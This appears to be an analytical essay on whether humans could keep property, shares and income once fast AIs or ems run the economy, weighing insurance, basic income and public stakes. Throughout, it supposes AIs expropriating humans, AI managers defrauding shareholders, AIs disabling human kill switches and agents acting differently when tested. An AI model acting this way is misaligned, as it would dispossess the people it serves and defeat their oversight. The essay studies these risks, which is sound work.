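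This dilution is not expropriation, and the essay's author expects that humans could live in extraordinary abundance even as their share approached zero. But dilution could still hurt them. If rents doubled every month while a woman's shares grew by only 50 per cent, she would eventually be unable to afford her home. The owners of the other 97 per cent of the economy would also probably have more influence over the law than humans did. The author thinks human political power would outlast human economic power, partly because governments have tended to expand welfare. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments built welfare states when they still needed workers.

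Shareholders can also lose control of the companies they own. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone who owns a small piece of every company has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would know even more and act faster than shareholders could follow.

Managers who stopped caring about shareholders could take away most of the value of their shares without taking the shares themselves. Suppose a woman owns 100 of the million shares in a company worth $100 million, so her stake is worth $10,000. The managers then issue nine million new shares and sell them for $1 each to a firm they control. The company is now worth $109 million, but each of its ten million shares is worth only $10.90, and her stake is worth $1,090. A court today would probably side with her, because the law requires managers to act in the interests of the company and its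 shareholders. She would lose this protection if lawmakers removed that duty or courts stopped enforcing it.

Taxes could do the same to every human owner at once. The land tax that forced the herder to sell was even-handed, and the government did not want to remove her. A hostile government would choose a tax because of who had to pay it. It might tax the capital of anyone who did no work. In an economy that doubled every month, a monthly tax of 50 per cent would stop the woman's shares from growing. At 60 per cent, $10,000 in shares would double to $20,000 in the first month and then fall to $8,000 after tax. By the end of a year she would have less than $700, even if she spent nothing.

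AIs that expected to become obsolete would have a reason to oppose this tax, but lawmakers could win them over by exempting retired AIs.

The people with the weakest claims would be the easiest to dispossess. A government could cancel a fishing family's customary right to the shore without alarming any shareholder. Dispossessing a tenant who lives on government payments would be easier still, because the government could end the payments without seizing anything.

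### Owners who run nothing

Many owners today keep their property without managing anything or being able to defend it. A pensioner may not know any of the managers at the companies that pay her dividends. Liechtenstein has no army, and neither Switzerland nor Austria tries to annex it. People who lose economic or military power therefore do not always lose their property soon afterward.

But these owners depend on others strong enough to enforce their claims. The pensioner is protected by large investors who hold the same kind of shares and can take dishonest managers to court. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait was far too weak to recover its territory, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Humans would similarly need allies among the AIs, or control over enough AIs of their own.

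Readers of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average covers only the families that survived with their titles and leaves out those that revolutions wiped out. They also noted that nobles made up several per cent of the population in some countries, a far larger share than lives on inherited land today. Losing power evidently didn't ruin every aristocrat, but it left their fortunes dependent on other people's decisions.

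Another reader argued that humans could keep most of their capital if their AIs were fully loyal to them. Aristocrats, by contrast, had to rely on managers and industrialists with ambitions of their own. If the aristocrats had owned half the capital, and half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, their position would have been much stronger.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that human owners could keep their wealth. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and capable AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earn wages, competition among copies may keep them near subsistence, and humans could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. The author sees no reason why competition would force humans to let AIs own capital, since a person can let an AI make all investment decisions and still keep the profits.

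The author also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would allow themselves to lose control. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time. This argument requires loyal and truthful AIs. Even then, the author thinks all humans might lose power, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AIs.

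This offers little comfort to people without valued assets. The author accepts that only a small fraction of humans own much capital, and that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. Power could then pass to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. If they wanted the herder's valley, they could change the law and send obedient AIs to clear it, and she would lose her land to other humans.

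## The view that humans need a stake arranged in advance

The tenant has no land to seize and no shares to dilute, so he could starve even in a fast economy where everyone is honest. Some economists conclude that people like him must get an income or assets of their own before they lose their jobs to machines. Hanson has long given the same advice. In the MIT IDE interview, he also suggested teaching children to be ready to emigrate to the new civilisation.

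One reason to arrange a stake early is that insurance has to be bought before the loss happens. Another is that governments raise most of their money from workers. According to *Forging a new AGI social contract*, income and payroll taxes make up 84 per cent of US federal revenue and corporate taxes only 9 per cent. If wages collapsed, the government would lose much of its income just as millions of people asked it for help.

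A firm gains nothing by paying a tax to keep the tenant as a customer, so that he can hand the money back in exchange for its products. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that demand would collapse without wages, leaving firms with goods they couldn't sell. But owners and AIs could buy from one another, and they might want robots and data centres more than anything the tenant buys.

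### Insurance against losing every job

Hanson's preferred solution, set out in *Robots took most jobs insurance*, is a financial asset that pays out only if machines suddenly take most jobs. He provisionally defines that event as labour force participation falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years and before some set date.

Suppose a trustee locks away $100 worth of shares in a global index fund and issues two certificates. The first turns into the shares if machines take most jobs by a set date, and the second does if they don't. Together the certificates are always worth as much as the shares. If investors think the event has a 5 per cent chance and wouldn't change the fund's value, the first certificate costs about $5 and the second about $95. A worker who buys the first gets $100 worth of the fund if machines take most jobs by that date. If they don't, an investor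 who bought the second earns a slightly higher return than the fund itself.

Workers could buy certificates gradually and switch to later dates as each deadline approached. If the event began to look likely, the certificates would rise in price, and people who had lost their jobs early could sell some to live on.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent annual risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. The $30,000 payout would equal one year's wages, but the worker would receive it as shares in a growing economy. If the shares doubled in value every 18 months, he could draw nearly $1,200 a month indefinitely.

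The draft definition needs work. Labour force statistics normally count unemployed people as part of the labour force if they are looking for a job, so most workers could be out of work without triggering the payout, as long as they kept looking. A decline spread over fifteen years might not trigger it either.

Hanson says he has not yet motivated anyone to set up the scheme. He thinks most of the work might be overturning regulations that stop people from selling such certificates to workers. Technology firms could buy them for their employees, and cities for their residents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could harm society in ways that would hurt insured people too. Hanson replied that society will suffer less harm if more people have insurance.

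Experience suggests that such markets don't appear on their own. The economist Robert Shiller proposed insurance for whole occupations before the coronavirus pandemic, but *Toward Livelihood Insurance* recounts that no market for it existed when restaurants closed. The US government acted as the insurer instead. It couldn't measure individual losses accurately, so it sent money to taxpayers generally, including many who had lost nothing.

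### A yearly income from taxes

A government could instead tax the owners of AI capital and pay everyone an income. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) thinks insurance suits a short rise in unemployment, but large and lasting unemployment calls for an income guarantee. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary unemployment insurance, because contributions from people in work normally fund it. It applies less to Hanson's certificates, because investors put up the assets beforehand.

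In *World Basic Income*, Hanson also suggests starting with a small basic income and tying it to average income, so that it grows with the economy. At 10 per cent of an average US income of $50,000, it would pay $5,000 a year, the average income at a commune he had visited in rural Virginia. He says a tax of less than 10 per cent on income above $5,000 could fund it. That is true if the government only tops up incomes below $5,000, but paying everyone the full amount would require a rate between 10 and 11.1 per cent.

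A local tax might raise very little, since the new economy could grow in a few distant cities. Hanson therefore proposes that a coalition of countries pay all their citizens the same basic income from a shared pool of assets and revenue. He thinks this is probably too much to hope for, and advises individuals and small groups to make their own arrangements.

### Shares for everyone

Someone who owns part of the fast economy has an income that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) distinguish two ways to spread ownership. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns assets such as shares in an index fund. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and can distribute the dividends, as Alaska's fund does, or spend them on public services, as Norway does.

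Several American politicians and executives have proposed a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of them (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). President Trump has also shown interest, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism exists for giving Americans such equity. The government can still buy or negotiate stakes one company at a time, as it did when it took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 (Mint, *'Maybe I should do it'*). The same article reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that leading AI companies each put 5 per cent of their shares into a government-run fund.

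In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5 per cent of six large companies at about $800 billion. That is roughly $2,300 for each American. If the economy doubled every month, this would be just enough to make someone who spends $2,000 a month rich, but it would be far too little if the economy doubled every 18 months. Divided among everyone alive, the $800 billion comes to $100 each, which is too little even for someone who lives on $200 a month in an economy that doubles monthly.

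Hill and Menke also object that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and share prices rose by 10 per cent a year, the fund would pay out about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then be empty. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds about $2.2 trillion and whose returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil profits do.

A company can also promise shares without giving anyone title to them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and lets its board add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Sultan and Shah note in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company has yet to disclose the baseline or how it will govern the fund. The fund might make payments to specific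 groups of people, but Anthropic would own it outright, so the tenant could benefit from it but couldn't sue for a dividend.

### Which policies work in which future

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the September 2026 survey, compares these policies across five futures. It starts from the input that limits growth, because the owners of that input collect most of the income. As long as some essential tasks still require people, workers keep a substantial share. Once AI can do every essential task, software is plentiful and physical capital, especially computers and robots, is the scarce input. Its owners' share of income then approaches 100 per cent.

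| Future | Who receives the income | Policies that reduce inequality |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of physical capital | Universal capital, or a basic income paid from taxes on capital; consumption, land and energy taxes help less |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | The same groups in the long run, after a period of higher inequality | The same; a tax on AI use helps for a while |
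| AI does every essential task | Owners of computers, robots and other physical capital | Universal capital, or a basic income paid from taxes on capital; consumption taxes may fail |
| Humans and AIs run separate economies | AIs, to a growing extent | The same policies, but they share out a shrinking human part |
| AIs run everything and disregard human property | Whoever the AIs choose | None |

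A "token tax" on the use of AI models performs worst in the long run. It can reduce inequality quickly, because very few people own AI companies, but as software becomes abundant, the income it taxes shrinks towards zero as a share of the economy. A consumption tax works well while wages are declining, but it could miss most of the economy if AIs used resources for purposes other than human consumption. Selling permits to build computers and robots, and paying citizens from the proceeds, would work much like a capital tax. Owners would find the permit charge harder to avoid than a capital tax, because they would have to pay it before building.

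The survey treats income that AIs keep for themselves in the two-economy future like income that foreigners take abroad, since the local population can't share in either. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes taxing large fortunes whether humans or AIs hold them. That would keep the tax base from shrinking if a government could still make AIs pay.

If AIs disregard human property altogether, the survey warns, every policy in it becomes irrelevant, including universal capital, its most durable option.

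The survey ranks policies by how much they reduce inequality, which isn't quite what matters to the tenant. Giving everyone the same sum changes nothing by this measure, because the gaps between people stay the same size, but that sum might be all he has to live on.

### What it would cost to feed everyone

Paying each of the world's 8 billion people $3,000 a year would cost $24 trillion. That is 20 per cent of current world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

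If population and prices stayed constant, the cost of the payments would fall to 10 per cent of world output after one doubling of output, 5 per cent after two and about 0.02 per cent after ten. Ten doublings would take ten months in Hanson's fastest scenario and 15 years if output doubled every 18 months. In the slower case, the payments would still cost 5 per cent of world output after three years, so the early years would be the hardest to pay for.

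Keeping people alive could cost far more than 0.02 per cent of output, because they need land and energy, which might grow far more slowly than output. Farming occupies more than a third of the world's land. Suppose that after the ten doublings people still need a third of all land, that all land together earns 1 per cent of output, and that their third commands an average rent. The rent alone would be 0.33 per cent of output, about 17 times the total of everyone's payments.

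Energy could cause the same difficulty. If output grew 1,024-fold while energy use grew only tenfold, people who kept using today's 20 terawatts would take a tenth of the world's energy. Others might be willing to pay far more than $3,000 per person for that share.

The payments could therefore become trivial for the fast economy to afford and still fail to keep anyone alive. A government could avoid this by promising food and housing directly, an approach Trammell and Ho call universal basic services. But it would then have to buy or reserve the land, which could cost many times 0.02 per cent.

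Another solution is to promise a share of output. One per cent of world output, divided equally, is only $150 a person today, but it would be $153,600 after output had doubled ten times. It would also keep pace with rents as long as land's share of income stayed constant. A government could pay each person $3,000 at first and switch to the 1 per cent share once that was worth more, during the fifth doubling.

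A stake would also help the herder, since dividends that rose with rents might cover a land tax that would otherwise force her to sell.

### What would hold each promise in place

A basic income requires a government to be willing to pay it every year. Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect governments to become unwilling once industry no longer needs workers. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour isn't highly valued. Wealthy taxpayers also have a reason to keep one another honest, since they fund the legal system that punishes cheating, and each expects to be punished if they cheat.

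Gulf Times' *The AI age requires inequality insurance* adds that later governments would find it politically difficult to cut benefits that many people enjoy. That is true of current democracies, where pensioners vote and their working children would have to support them if pensions were cut. But the experience of these democracies is much weaker evidence about a society where nobody earns a wage and human votes may count for little.

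Insurance depends on a solvent insurer instead of a willing government. An ordinary insurer that had promised $30,000 to each of 100 million workers would owe $3 trillion at once, so it could easily go bankrupt in the event it had insured against. Hanson's certificates reduce this risk because the assets already exist and a trustee holds them. Somebody still has to rule that the event has happened, and that ruling would make the other certificates worthless to whoever holds them. After the payout, the worker owns shares, and his safety depends on whether others respect his ownership of them.

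Of the stakes a person could hold, a company share depends on the fewest people acting on his behalf. The company pays dividends to all its shareholders, so he receives his with the rest, wherever it moves its headquarters. A sovereign wealth fund can also collect dividends from companies that move abroad, but a government that had stopped caring about him could keep the fund and cancel his payments.

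Shares that only humans can hold may be much less secure than ordinary shares, which retired AIs might also own. If the tenant holds a special citizen's share that he can't sell and no AI can buy, lawmakers could cancel the whole class of shares without alarming any other owner, so Assadi's argument about precedent would hardly apply.

Trammell and Ho consider a more drastic safeguard, in which each citizen owns actual equipment fitted with a kill switch. If the government or the companies broke their promises, people could turn the machines off, much as workers go on strike. Trammell and Ho present this as the extreme end of a range of options and warn of immense risks if it were done badly. A working switch would make robbing humans less worthwhile. However, it would also give AIs a reason to disable the switches first, and a machine that works 1,000 times faster than its owner would have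 plenty of time to look for a way to do so.

### Lost shares, poor countries and unwilling owners

People might sell their shares, lose them in bad investments or borrow against them until nothing was left. According to the survey, universal capital would stop reducing inequality if people could trade or accumulate their holdings. Governments can forbid sales and limit borrowing, as the United States does with future social security payments. Owners could still spend their dividends freely, but they couldn't sell shares to buy a home before rents rose, and their shares would belong to the separate class that lawmakers can cancel most easily.

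Most countries have no large AI companies to tax, and the offers so far tend to be limited to one country. In October 2026, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Elon Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, which does nothing for a child in India. One proposal in the survey would charge companies according to their sales in each country, so that they couldn't avoid paying by moving. This would raise little in a country whose people had lost their wages and could no longer buy much.

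A poor country could instead buy foreign assets while its people still earn money. Suppose average income is $2,000 and the government sets aside 2 per cent of it for ten years. Ignoring any returns, that comes to $400 a person, far less than anyone would need in ordinary shares if the economy doubled every 18 months. But if certificates like Hanson's cost 5 cents for each dollar they would pay out, $400 would buy $8,000 of cover. Insurance therefore suits poor countries better than a fund, because it puts their small savings towards the one outcome in which their people would need them. If the event didn't happen by the set date, they would have to keep buying new certificates.

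Owners of capital have good reason to resist all of this. They can move assets to countries with lower taxes, and according to the survey, they will probably lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. If output doubles every year and the basic income rises by only 50 per cent a year, its share of output falls by a quarter each year and by about 94 per cent over ten years. International agreements could make it harder to move assets, but a country that stayed out of them would attract capital from countries that taxed it.

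Some AI companies are volunteering to share their gains. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests they may be seeking insurance for themselves against regulation and Chinese competition. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution volunteered by the companies can't work, partly because social contracts tend to come from pressure on the powerful. The argument is too sweeping if a company irrevocably hands over shares, since courts will enforce the new owners' titles. But it is convincing about promises that a board can revise later, when the people relying on them can no longer strike.

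Hanson's certificates avoid some of this conflict because the trades are voluntary. Investors who doubt that machines will take most jobs can profit by selling protection to workers who fear it. Those investors are easiest to find while that outcome seems remote, and the certificates become more expensive with each sign that it is approaching.

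## Does the speed of machine minds make expropriation a matter of time?

Bryan Caplan argues in his Econlib review of the book that Hanson's reasons for ems to leave retired humans alone would have to hold for a very long time, because ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he writes, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. Caplan himself expects ems to be docile, so he offers the figure only as a consequence of Hanson's assumption that they would behave like people.

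### How small risks add up

Let *p* be the chance that one generation of ems expropriates humans, and *n* the number of generations. Humans get through one generation unharmed with probability 1 − p. If each generation's chance is independent of the others, they get through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one generation expropriates them is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

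If *p* is 0.5 per cent, Caplan's 40 per cent requires about 100 generations a year. The typical em lives through 1,000 subjective years each calendar year, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. With human generations of 25 years, there would be 40 a year and the risk would be 18 per cent. Caplan could reply that Hanson estimates typical em speed only to within a factor of four. At 2,500 times human speed, which is within that range, 25-year generations would come to 100 a year.

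A generation of ems is hard to define because a new em is usually a copy of an adult. It could be a career, which Hanson told MIT IDE might last a subjective century. The table keeps *p* at 0.5 per cent and ems at 1,000 times human speed. It includes a second year because Hanson thinks the em era might last that long.

| Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk over one year | Risk over two years |
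|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 50 subjective years | 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan gives no evidence for 0.5 per cent, and the result depends heavily on it. With 100 generations a year, *p* would have to be about 0.01 per cent to keep the yearly risk to 1 per cent. If each generation lasted ten subjective years, human claims would then last 100,000 subjective years on average, roughly ten times as long as people have farmed. No legal system is old enough to show that its risk of failure is that low.

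### Hanson's reply

Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied only that he had offered a reasonable hope, with "few guarantees". In a further Econlib post, Caplan said his argument implied that humans were likely to be wiped out one year into the em era, and asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

Caplan asks a fair question but overstates his own result. A 40 per cent chance is less than even, and his original calculation was about expropriation, which people can survive.

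Hanson and Caplan debated in October 2016 at the Soho Forum, a New York debate series. Hanson defended the resolution that robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages (The Soho Forum, *Robots will eventually dominate the world*, 2023). Caplan reported afterwards, in Bet On It's *Against Robotic Panic*, that Hanson had admitted a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. In a comment under the same post on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent, not at least, though he wasn't sure what he had said.

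The 30 per cent is an upper limit, so the true risk could be 1 per cent. The figure also covers only extermination. Ems could take everything humans own without killing them, so the risk of expropriation could be higher.

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much human extinction would matter. Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10, and Econlib (2016) published the answers. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage. If biological humans died out a year after that, the rating would fall to 4.9. Caplan accused him of treating imminent extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Hanson replied that the drop would be a huge harm, because the total value of the future is huge. These ratings may help to explain why Hanson can discuss a 30 per cent risk so calmly, though they don't affect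 how likely the loss is.

### What the risk depends on

Caplan's calculation assumes that risk builds up with subjective time. This is plausible for risks from decisions. A thousand years of em politics could bring many changes of government and new ideologies, any of which could be hostile to humans. Ems' personal ties to humans would also weaken over that time. A ten-minute phone call with a human parent would take a week of a typical em's life unless the em slowed down for it.

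Assadi's examples of irrational violence support Caplan here. Assadi told Filan on AXRP that the world wars were unnecessary and came from very stupid decisions or very bad preferences, and he argued that a rational AI would avoid such things. But the wars still happened, and a society that makes a thousand years' worth of decisions has many chances to make a similar mistake.

Other risks depend on physical work, which takes calendar time. Ems could debate, pass and carry out the cancellation of a woman's shares before she woke up, because they would only have to change a register. To clear the herder's remote valley, they would have to build machines and send them there. Thinking faster would not shorten a week's journey, although the ems would experience the wait as 19 years. If the chance to seize remote land arose once with each monthly doubling of the economy, there would be 12 chances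 a year, and a 0.5 per cent risk at each would add up to about 6 per cent a year.

Risk could also be concentrated in particular events, with little risk between them. For trained AI systems, the obvious event is the arrival of a new model, since copies of one model may all make the same choice. Four new models a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of turning on humans, would give a yearly risk of 2 per cent, no matter how many subjective years the copies lived through. If fast AI researchers produced new models every few days, the risk would be close to Caplan's figure again. A sudden rise in the value of land is another such event. The herder might be safe for a thousand subjective years, until somebody wants her valley.

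### Would a long record of respect make humans safer?

Successive generations of ems would have a great deal in common, though the formula treats their chances of expropriating humans as independent. Most ems would be copies of the same few hundred people, and Hanson expects most to be near a peak productive age of 50 or more. Each generation would therefore consist largely of the same minds as the one before, at the same stage of life. If one generation decided to leave humans alone, the next would probably do the same.

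Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of em society. In one, each generation has a 1 per cent chance of expropriating humans. In the other, none ever does. Someone who doesn't know which kind has formed would put the first generation's chance at 0.5 per cent, as Caplan does. Over 100 generations, the total risk is 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under Caplan's formula. Over 1,000 generations, it is 50 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent. After 100 generations without a seizure, the peaceful kind has become more likely, and the estimated risk for the next generation falls to 0.27 per cent.

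Expropriation is therefore a matter of time only if the risk per generation stays high enough. If the risk started at 0.5 per cent and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed 1 per cent. Assadi's estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent risk of catastrophe also makes sense only if the risk per generation is tiny or falls quickly. At a constant 0.5 per cent and 100 generations a year, the total risk would reach 10 per cent in about 11 weeks.

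The risk of expropriation might fall as humans' share of wealth shrinks and as AIs come to depend on existing property law, which Assadi expects. Fast thinking might speed up that dependence, since AIs would have a thousand subjective years to build contracts, loans and companies on top of the law.

However, AIs may have a good record only because they have not yet had a reason to behave differently. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI stops providing for humans once it can reach its goal without doing so.

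Speed also weakens the deterrent that Salib and Goldstein rely on, which is the prospect of many small trades. With their payoffs, it works only if AIs discount each exchange by less than 0.06 per cent relative to the one before. Suppose an AI runs at 1,000 times human speed, discounts the future by 1 per cent per subjective year and trades with humans once a day. It waits 2.7 subjective years between exchanges, so it discounts each one by about 2.7 per cent. The total payoff from all its future trade with humans is then about 110, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. Trading every few minutes would restore the deterrent, but humans would need something to sell that often.

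### When one breach makes the next more likely

Assadi expects AIs to refrain from expropriation because a single case would shake confidence in all property. Filan pointed out on AXRP that this could also make the system unstable. Perhaps each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating someone, and once one has done it, the others have less reason to refrain. Assadi agreed that this could cause a chain reaction and found it somewhat concerning.

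Filan applied the 0.5 per cent to each AI, not to each generation. If 100 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would attempt expropriation would be 39 per cent, even without centuries of subjective time. A single AI might manage only a small theft, though, so the outcome depends largely on what the other AIs do next.

Suppose each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach, and each breach takes only part of what humans own. If breaches are independent, the chance of two or more over 100 generations is 9 per cent. If the first breach raises the chance to 5 per cent in every later generation, the chance of two or more is 33 per cent. The chance of a first breach is the same in both cases, but humans are far more likely to lose property again in the second.

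Assadi answers that AIs might police one another. He says the United States should have policed white settlers in this way when they invaded Cherokee land. It lacked the police to keep the settlers out, and President Andrew Jackson then broke the government's treaties and expelled the Cherokees. According to Assadi, other tribes no longer took American offers seriously, which made later wars worse and harmed the Americans greatly.

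The Cherokee case shows that a breach can hurt those who commit it, but that did not prevent this one or stop the taking of land further west. Filan objected that the United States could hardly have policed its own president. Assadi accepted that, even with property rights in place, humans would be in trouble if AIs saw them the way Jackson saw the Cherokees.

AIs policing theft would also have to stop 98 of every 100 attempts to cut the chance of dispossession from 0.5 per cent per generation to 0.01 per cent. They could act as fast as the thieves, but they would have little selfish reason to protect a family with only a customary claim to a beach.

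### Owners who cannot react in time

Even a lawful attack on human property could be over before the owners understood it. Suppose a government gives 30 days' notice of a new tax on shares. A human shareholder has a month to respond, while fast ems have 82 subjective years to lobby and look for loopholes. A typical em lives through 11 months while the shareholder sleeps for eight hours. The whole em era might begin and end between two elections held four years apart, and a two-year lawsuit might end after the era was over.

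She would also have trouble selling in time. If she agreed a fixed price for an asset whose value rose with the economy, and the sale took three months, she would receive an eighth of what the asset was worth by then. Moving abroad might take her weeks, and the country she chose could change its laws before she arrived.

In his chapter on humans, Hanson expects people to change how they think and behave only modestly over the entire em era. Most of the substantial changes in their lives would come from outside, through wars, new products, and changes in wages, interest rates and land rents.

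To protect their claims, humans would therefore need agents working at em speed, such as lawyers and fund managers. These agents might be cheap, since em wages would be low. But a client who read her trustee's report once a month would be reviewing 83 subjective years of decisions each time. Caplan's arithmetic also applies to the trustees' honesty. If each generation of trustees had a 0.5 per cent chance of turning dishonest, the chance that at least one would do so within 100 generations is 39 per cent.

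She could reduce the risk by requiring three separate lines of trustees to approve every withdrawal. If any line that became dishonest stayed dishonest, the chance that all three would be dishonest by the end of the year is about 6 per cent. This safeguard works only if the lines are independent, which copies of the same mind would not be. It would not help if lawmakers cancelled the shares.

A law could also protect slow owners by requiring several months' notice before any change to their property. Retired ems running at human speed would need the same protection, so they might support the rule too. Fast ems would have to accept delays that each felt like centuries to them.

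The herder would have to hire an agent before anyone wanted her land, when she had little money and no obvious reason to do so. The tenant has no property for an agent to manage. He would need someone to defend his government payments. If the government stopped them, he could run out of food before he found a lawyer.

### How to find out

Historians could test some of these possibilities by listing past expropriations and what preceded each one. If most followed a jump in the price of land or minerals, it would be a mistake to multiply the risk by the number of em generations. The same list could show whether old property systems fail less often than new ones. But history can't separate the effects of subjective time from those of calendar time, because all humans think at roughly the same speed.

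Researchers could test Caplan's argument by creating societies of AI agents in which some members own property but produce nothing, then running them at different speeds. If faster societies had more seizures per day but the same number per decision, Caplan would be right to count subjective time. Repeating each run many times would test whether the chances of seizure are independent over time. A steady rate of seizures across the runs would fit his formula. If some societies had a seizure early and the rest never did, the risk would depend mainly on how a society began. The agents might behave differently if they recognised the test, so a peaceful result would be weak evidence about a real economy.

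## What happens when land that nobody wanted becomes valuable?

The herder's best protection so far has been that nobody else wants her valley. That protection ends when the fast economy runs short of something the valley has, and energy could run short early.

### How long the rest of Earth would stay unwanted

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If energy use doubled every month, it would reach that amount in about 13 months.

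Remote land would attract interest much sooner. A solar farm delivers very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At that rate, solar farms could supply all the energy people use today from 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1 per cent of the world's land. After energy use had doubled six times, they would need 128 million of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land. Panels that produced four times as much power would delay that point by only two months.

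For most of that time, the herder would see little sign of trouble. Three months before panels covered the last hectare, seven eighths of the land would still have none.

Nuclear power needs far less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A hundredfold increase, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would release 2,000 terawatts, or about 4 watts for every square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about the same size. After 13 doublings, Earth would have to give off at least twice as much heat as it does now. Because a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, the surface would eventually become more than 50°C hotter. The herder would have to leave long before that, though her title was intact and nobody had set foot in her valley. (Solar panels add much less heat, since the ground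 would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.)

Energy use might grow more slowly than output. If it doubled only once for every two doublings of output, the 13 months would become 25.

Industry could also move into space. A reader of Hanson's reply to Caplan estimated that ems could surround the Sun with solar collectors in about two years, assuming monthly doubling and solar cells a micron thick, made in the quantities in which people now make cement. But the reader also expected the early em economy to cover most of the Earth. Expansion into space might therefore come too late to keep the fast economy out of the valley.

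Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans for a while. But even if ems live only in those cities, they might get their power from land outside them.

### When people bother to define ownership

*Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) gives the standard account of what happens to ownership when something becomes valuable. It argues that people create property rights once the gains from having them exceed the cost of setting them up and policing them. A new technology or market can push the gains above the cost.

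His main example is the Montagnais, an indigenous people who lived around Quebec. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded no evidence of private land. Each beaver killed left fewer for everyone else, but families took only what they needed, so the loss was too small to be worth preventing. The fur trade then made beavers valuable, and people hunted many more of them. By 1723, according to an anonymous account, hunters were marking out their own grounds by cutting their crests into trees. A starving man could still eat another's beaver if he left the fur and tail.

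No such hunting grounds developed on the southwestern plains. The animals there had less commercial value, and they wandered so far that fencing off a territory would have achieved little.

This explains why the herder may have no deed. While nobody else wanted the valley, drawing its boundaries wasn't worth the trouble. It also predicts that somebody will draw them once the valley becomes valuable, but not whose name will go on the deed. The Montagnais divided the land among the people already hunting on it. Banner (2002), in *Transitions between Property Regimes*, points out that Demsetz's account lacks a mechanism for getting from the old system to the new one, a problem because the change is likely to be costly. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* adds that the beaver example assumes rules that already restrain violence. Without such rules, a stronger group could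 have responded to the price of fur by driving the Montagnais out.

### When a stronger party buys and when it takes

Anderson and McChesney (1994) argue in *Raid or Trade?* that whether American settlers bought land from Native Americans or fought for it depended on the relative costs of bargaining and fighting.

A simplified version of the argument needs five quantities besides the cost of bargaining. Suppose a newcomer values a piece of land at V, would win a fight for it with probability *p*, and would spend *c* on the fight. The owner values the land at B and would spend *k* defending it. Fighting is worth pV − c to the newcomer, so the most he would pay to avoid it is

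V − (pV − c) = (1 − p)V + c

The owner can expect (1 − p)B − k from a fight and will accept anything above that. The two sides can strike a deal if the most the newcomer will offer exceeds the least the owner will accept by more than the cost of bargaining.

Suppose the herder's valley is worth $1 million to a power company and $200,000 to her. If they fought over it, the company would win nine times in ten and spend $100,000, while she would spend $5,000. Rather than fight, the company will pay up to $200,000 for the valley, and she will accept anything over $15,000. If better machines let the company win 999 times in 1,000 at a cost of $1,000, the most it will pay falls to $2,000. She would then do better to give up the valley for nothing than to spend $5,000 on a fight she would almost certainly lose.

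In both cases the company prefers to buy, and nobody gets hurt. A long history of peaceful purchases is therefore weak evidence that the owners were secure, since they may have sold because they had no hope of refusing.

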